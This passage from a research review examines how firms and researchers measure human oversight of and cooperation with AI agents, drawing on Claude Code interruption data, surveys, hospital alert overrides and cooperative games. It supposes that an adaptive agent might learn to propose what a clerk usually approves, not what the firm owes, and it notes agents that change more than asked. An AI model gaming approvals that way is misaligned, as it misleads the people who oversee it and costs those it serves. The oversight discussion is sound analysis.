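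Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from Anna's way of working towards Ben's. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The two rates are averages, so many of the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product then started new users on manual approval.

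Not every interruption is a correction either. Claude classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
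| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

If these shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupted to give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

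Claude also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. A user whose agent asks good questions may have less reason to step in. These findings come from one company's product, which people mostly use to write software. Software is easier to test than, say, legal advice, so watching and interrupting may work less well in other fields.

Surveys give some evidence that people keep watching agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals,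 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards or closer review of the actions they approved. Watching agents becomes harder when someone runs several at once. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those in a middle group.

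Long tasks seem to get little attention while they run. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used data from Claude Code, classed supervision as low if a person was active for at most 30% of a turn. This was true of 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest ones. Part of the difference arises because a turn ends when the person steps in, so only turns that people leave alone can become very long. The data also don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information.

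People differ in when they interrupt an agent and what they do afterwards. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with an agent that browses the web. One group rarely stepped in, a second stepped in late and finished the task themselves, a third took turns with the agent throughout, and a fourth made short, early corrections and handed control back. Counting interruptions therefore wouldn't show whether people were correcting the agent or taking over its task. People also stepped in to state preferences they hadn't thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste, so an interruption doesn't always mean that the agent did something wrong.

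### Undoing the result

If nobody stops a mistake in time, the clerk may still be able to reverse it. She can recall a payment or restore an earlier version of the ledger, but she can't take back raw invoices that the auditor has already seen. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Approving actions without checking them is more reasonable when they can be reversed, provided that somebody looks at the result while there is still time to undo it.

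### Records that reveal oversight

A firm can't tell from approval rates alone whether its staff are really supervising an agent. It could plant occasional test requests that do nothing if approved. Each person would need a fair number of tests, because if a clerk stops 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The tests also have to be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes will look harder than usual.

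Time per decision is most useful when the firm compares it across decisions. If the clerk spends no longer on a $40,000 payment to a new supplier than on a $40 payment to a familiar one, she probably isn't adjusting her scrutiny to the risk. Later reversals show which approvals were wrong, but only when somebody noticed the mistake. To use reversals, the firm needs a record linking each approval to what the agent then did. Only 41 of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' study said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

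## Whether accepting more means cooperating more

A firm that logs every approval and refusal may want to use the log to score how well its staff work with the agent. One obvious scale ranks responses to a suggestion from lowest to highest as ignoring, overriding, adjusting and accepting it. On this scale, a clerk who accepts more of her agent's suggestions counts as cooperating more.

### The case for one scale

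Such a scale would be easy to use. If the software records which suggestions the clerk opens, the firm can score most of her responses without finding out which invoices were right. One could also use the scale to compare a clerk with a radiologist, or this year with last year, because people in every job follow some suggestions and not others.

The order from ignoring to accepting also makes some sense as a scale of cooperation. Someone who overrides a suggestion has at least considered it, and someone who adjusts it has used part of it. A team that never heeds one of its members isn't cooperating with that member, even if it gets good results. The radiologists who stopped using their AI's output, for example, were no longer working with it, though they may have read the scans well.

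In some jobs, accepting a request is a fair measure of cooperation. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) defined cooperation as action that benefits a group but disadvantages the individual. Suppose an agent that schedules staff for one hospital asks a person who schedules staff for another to lend it a nurse. By agreeing, the person risks being short of staff if more patients arrive, but does so for the benefit of both hospitals.

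The invoice clerk's situation is different, because clicking "approve" takes her almost no effort, while comparing the invoice with the delivery note takes time. By Chiou's definition, that comparison is the cooperative part of her response, whether she then accepts or refuses.

### The best response depends on the invoice

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $4,800 for twelve chairs when only eleven arrived.

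| The clerk's response | Score | Result for the firm | What the agent could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the suggestion | Lowest | The supplier waits for its money | Nothing |
| Refuses and notes that a chair is missing | Second lowest | The supplier waits until it corrects the invoice | The amount is wrong, and why |
| Pays $4,400 | Second highest | The firm pays what it owes | The amount is $400 too high |
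| Approves $4,800 unread | Highest | The firm overpays by $400 | The amount is right, which is false |

Accepting has the highest score, but it is the only response that overpays the supplier. An agent that learns from approvals would also wrongly treat it as confirmation that its suggestion was right. Overriding would be best if the whole invoice were forged, and accepting would be best if all twelve chairs had arrived, so no fixed ranking of the responses can always match how well they serve the firm.

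Refusing a suggestion with a reason tells the agent more than ignoring the suggestion, but only if the reason is informative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a hospital alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode the alert 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of the overrides were plans to do something else first, and they suggest how to improve the alert, for instance by asking for a second reading before recommending a drug.

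In two Saudi hospitals, the reasons were much less useful. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which explains very little. Of the 13,461 comments they typed, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise such comments, but this can only help when the comments contain reasons.

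Sometimes researchers have to ask people directly why a suggestion is overridden. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 different alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of the eleven reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient was taking before admission, and they overrode it 99% of the time. A panel of specialists explained that the reminder appears when a physician opens the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished with it. A physician who dismisses the reminder and lets the pharmacist finish is arguably cooperating with a colleague.

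Staff overrode another alert, about isolating infectious patients, much more often from around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Al Wahsh and colleagues' technical group found no error in the alert's logic. An acceptance score would have made the staff look less cooperative, although the policy change explained at least part of the rise in overrides.

### Adding a second dimension

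One way to keep the scale is to add a separate score for how closely people engage with each suggestion. If an agent suggests paying an invoice, a clerk who checks the invoice and pays it would score high on both acceptance and engagement, and one who ignores the suggestion would score low on both. A clerk who checks the invoice and refuses to pay would score high only on engagement, and one who approves it without reading it would score high only on acceptance.

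Measuring engagement as well as acceptance separates careful refusals from neglect, and careful approvals from automatic ones. But it doesn't explain why a clerk who checks an invoice and refuses to pay it should count as less cooperative than one who checks it and pays. If the invoice is forged, the clerk who refuses is plainly no less cooperative. Her cooperation here depends on whether she checked, and the acceptance score adds no information about it.

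Engaging more with an agent's suggestions isn't always better. If errors are rare enough, checking every invoice costs a firm more than it saves. People who work well together often don't check each other's work when it is reliable.

The second dimension could instead measure how much a response benefits the joint result. This would rank responses to forged invoices correctly and, over many cases, show whether the clerk's responses help. But the firm would then need to know which suggestions were right, so the scale would lose its main practical advantage.

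Acceptance is a better measure of an agent's influence than of cooperation. Firms should know how much influence an agent has, because its mistakes can spread quickly if everyone follows its suggestions, and it is a waste of money if no one does. To measure cooperation, researchers have to observe what the agent does as well as what the person does.

### Lending staff to an agent

In *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*, Erin Chiou and John Lee studied both sides of the exchange between a person and an agent. They gave the two equal authority in a simulated hospital system because they wanted to look beyond how people supervise a more or less reliable machine. Chiou's dissertation describes the experiments in more detail.

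Participants assigned patients and staff to rooms in one hospital while an agent ran another. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. Each hospital had six rooms but started with only three nurses, so a busy hospital had to borrow nurses from the other. Patients arrived quickly at one hospital and slowly at the other, and later this reversed. Participants had to treat as many patients as possible, and after each trial they saw a graph of the total for both hospitals.

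Each participant worked with two agents in turn. The more cooperative agent always lent available staff when two or fewer patients were waiting, and half the time when its waiting room was nearly full. It asked for staff only when the participant had some to lend. The less cooperative agent was 50 percentage points less likely to lend at every queue length, and it asked for staff whenever it was short.

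In the first experiment, 36 people started with a quiet period. They accepted 35.8% of the cooperative agent's requests and 23% of the other agent's, not counting requests for staff they didn't have. The two hospitals together also treated more patients when the agent was cooperative. That increase wasn't due only to people's generosity, since the cooperative agent itself lent more staff and asked at better times.

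Even in this task, which suits the acceptance scale well, lending more wasn't always better. Participants lent the less cooperative agent about 10% more staff than they received from it, and lent the cooperative agent about 19% less than they received. Yet the joint result was better with the cooperative agent. Chiou suggests that participants and the less cooperative agent might both have done better if participants had kept slightly more staff.

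In the second experiment, another 36 people started with a rush of patients. They were slow to ask for help, and their requests peaked only towards the end of the rush, when patients had already piled up. But they still tended to agree when the agent asked them for staff. Chiou concluded that cooperation may have a proactive side and a responsive side. Counting how often people accept requests measures only the responsive side, so it would not show a problem if someone agreed to every request but never asked for a nurse she needed.

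In a further experiment with two groups of 25 people, Chiou removed requests, so participants and agents could give each other staff without being asked or needing the recipient's agreement. More staff moved between the hospitals than in the earlier version, and joint scores were higher. People also gave staff to the cooperative agent at more useful times than to the other agent. An acceptance score could not have measured these differences, because there was nothing to accept or refuse. The comparison with the earlier version is less certain than the comparison between agents, because it involves different people and a redesigned task.

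### A responsive exchange

In *Trusting Automation*, a review of research on trust, Chiou and Lee (2023) generalised this approach. They argued that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person and the two can resolve conflicts between their goals. Lee and See had recommended calibrating people's trust in automation, but Chiou and Lee argued that the goal should be neither to calibrate trust nor to maximise it.

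Suppose the clerk refuses to pay $4,800 and notes that a chair is missing. A responsive agent prepares a payment of $4,400, asks the supplier for a corrected invoice and compares the next invoice with the delivery note before proposing to pay it. An unresponsive agent proposes $4,800 again the next morning. The clerk's response is the same in both cases, so a score based only on her response would be the same for both agents.

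The clerk still needs calibrated trust when the agent is responsive, because she has to decide which of its suggestions to check. Responsiveness could also make that decision harder, since an agent that adapts to her preferences might learn to propose what she usually approves instead of what the firm owes.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee partly address this problem with a plan for measuring what they call responsivity. One of their five criteria is that the machine should put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the user's own. The other four are that it has what it needs for the task and reports when it doesn't, anticipates the user's needs, makes the division of work clear, and keeps track of changing circumstances. They drew these criteria from their own list of known problems, which they were still comparing with earlier studies. They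 had not yet tested a scoring system with people.

### Good scores without much cooperation

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks prepare onion soup together. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, then serve the soup in a dish. In one kitchen, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass things to each other. In another, each cook can work alone, but passing onions across a counter is quicker.

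*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured cooperation in the game by whether one player's action makes the other's possible. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions are interdependent. They count as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks weren't just passing it back and forth. By the same measure, the clerk and her agent would cooperate when she counts the chairs and the agent uses her count to prepare the payment.

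In the main study, 31 people played with four kinds of agent, which had learned the game by trial and error. In the kitchen where cooperation was necessary, teams with more constructive handovers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. Some of that correlation is expected, because nobody can finish a soup there without a handover. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and teams with the highest-scoring agent there averaged just 1.9 constructive handovers.

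The people often gave the agents an opening, for instance by leaving an onion on the counter. In the optional kitchen, the agents missed 70% to 98% of these openings, depending on the agent, and in the other kitchen they missed 37% to 41%. Some of these may not have been invitations, because a player can put an onion down just to free her hands.

Here the agent ignored the person more often than the person ignored the agent. A record of how often people accept an agent's suggestions would not show this, and neither would the team's score. When agents played with copies of themselves in the optional kitchen, two kinds of agent each earned 120 points, but one kind averaged 10.2 constructive handovers and the other 1.8.

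However, when Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with an extra reward for constructive handovers, the agents made more of them but scored about the same in the game. The extra cooperation may still help if a partner is slow or gets stuck, though the similar scores don't show that it does.

A log of responses also shows refusals, which a measure of handovers misses. If the clerk reads the agent's proposal and correctly refuses it, she has protected the firm, but nothing passes between them that either uses in a later step, so a measure of handovers would record no cooperation.

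### When the agent and the person want different things

The clerk and her agent both work for the firm, so they should serve the same goals. But when a supplier's agent proposes a new price, accepting it might benefit both companies or just cost the clerk's firm money. Economists study this kind of conflict with games in which people can gain at a partner's expense.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat human and AI partners in such games. In one, the first player can end the game, leaving each player with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. A point was worth two cents, so taking advantage of a trusting partner earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

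When the first player had taken the risk, 75% of people shared the gains if that player was human, but only 34% did if it was an AI. Low expectations of the AI can't explain the difference, because people expected both kinds of partner to cooperate about equally often (79% for humans and 83% for AI). In another game, people who betrayed a cooperative partner would earn more than the partner but less than if they had cooperated. There, they cooperated with AI about as often as with humans, apparently because they cared more about the money than about beating the AI.

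"Exploitation" may be a harsh word for this, since a machine has no use for points, and Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that taking them may often be rational. Taking points matters more when the agent represents somebody, as a supplier's agent does. The behaviour also isn't universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated with AI as much as with humans (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

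These were single encounters, but people usually deal with an agent more than once. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more that round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of this game against each of three opponents, introduced as a person, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were really the language model GPT-4 Turbo.

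People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed person and about 48% with each declared machine. They also took 14% longer to decide with the supposed person than with the declared language model. Jiang and colleagues' forgiveness score was also higher with the supposed person, but they counted the opponent's friendly moves before cooperation resumed, so a higher score could also mean that people needed more persuading.

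People seem to cooperate much more when they can talk to the AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) ran a similar game with 234 people, most of whom played against the newer model GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. People cooperated in 49% of rounds if they couldn't communicate with the AI, 84% if they could chat with it once before each game and 85% if they could chat before every round.

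Another group chatted with a human partner before every round and cooperated about eight percentage points less than people did with the AI. That gap was borderline statistically significant and was no longer clear in the last three games. Nobody played a human without chatting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still have treated the AI worse than a human if they couldn't chat.

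Games like these measure whether people will give up some of their own gain for a partner, which a count of accepted suggestions doesn't. But because players know exactly what each move does, the games can't show whether someone can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, which is most of the clerk's job. A log of accepted suggestions can show this if someone later finds out which suggestions were right.

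When people in the chat experiment could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human was to copy the partner's last move, while the most common one with the AI was to cooperate whatever it did. Anwar and Georgalos caution that their data don't cleanly separate these strategies, because both lead to the same moves as long as the partner cooperates, and the AI rarely defected first. Approval records have the same problem, because as long as the agent is right, a clerk who approves everything is hard to tell apart from one who would refuse a bad invoice. An experimenter could distinguish the players by making the AI defect on purpose, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command to see who would stop it.
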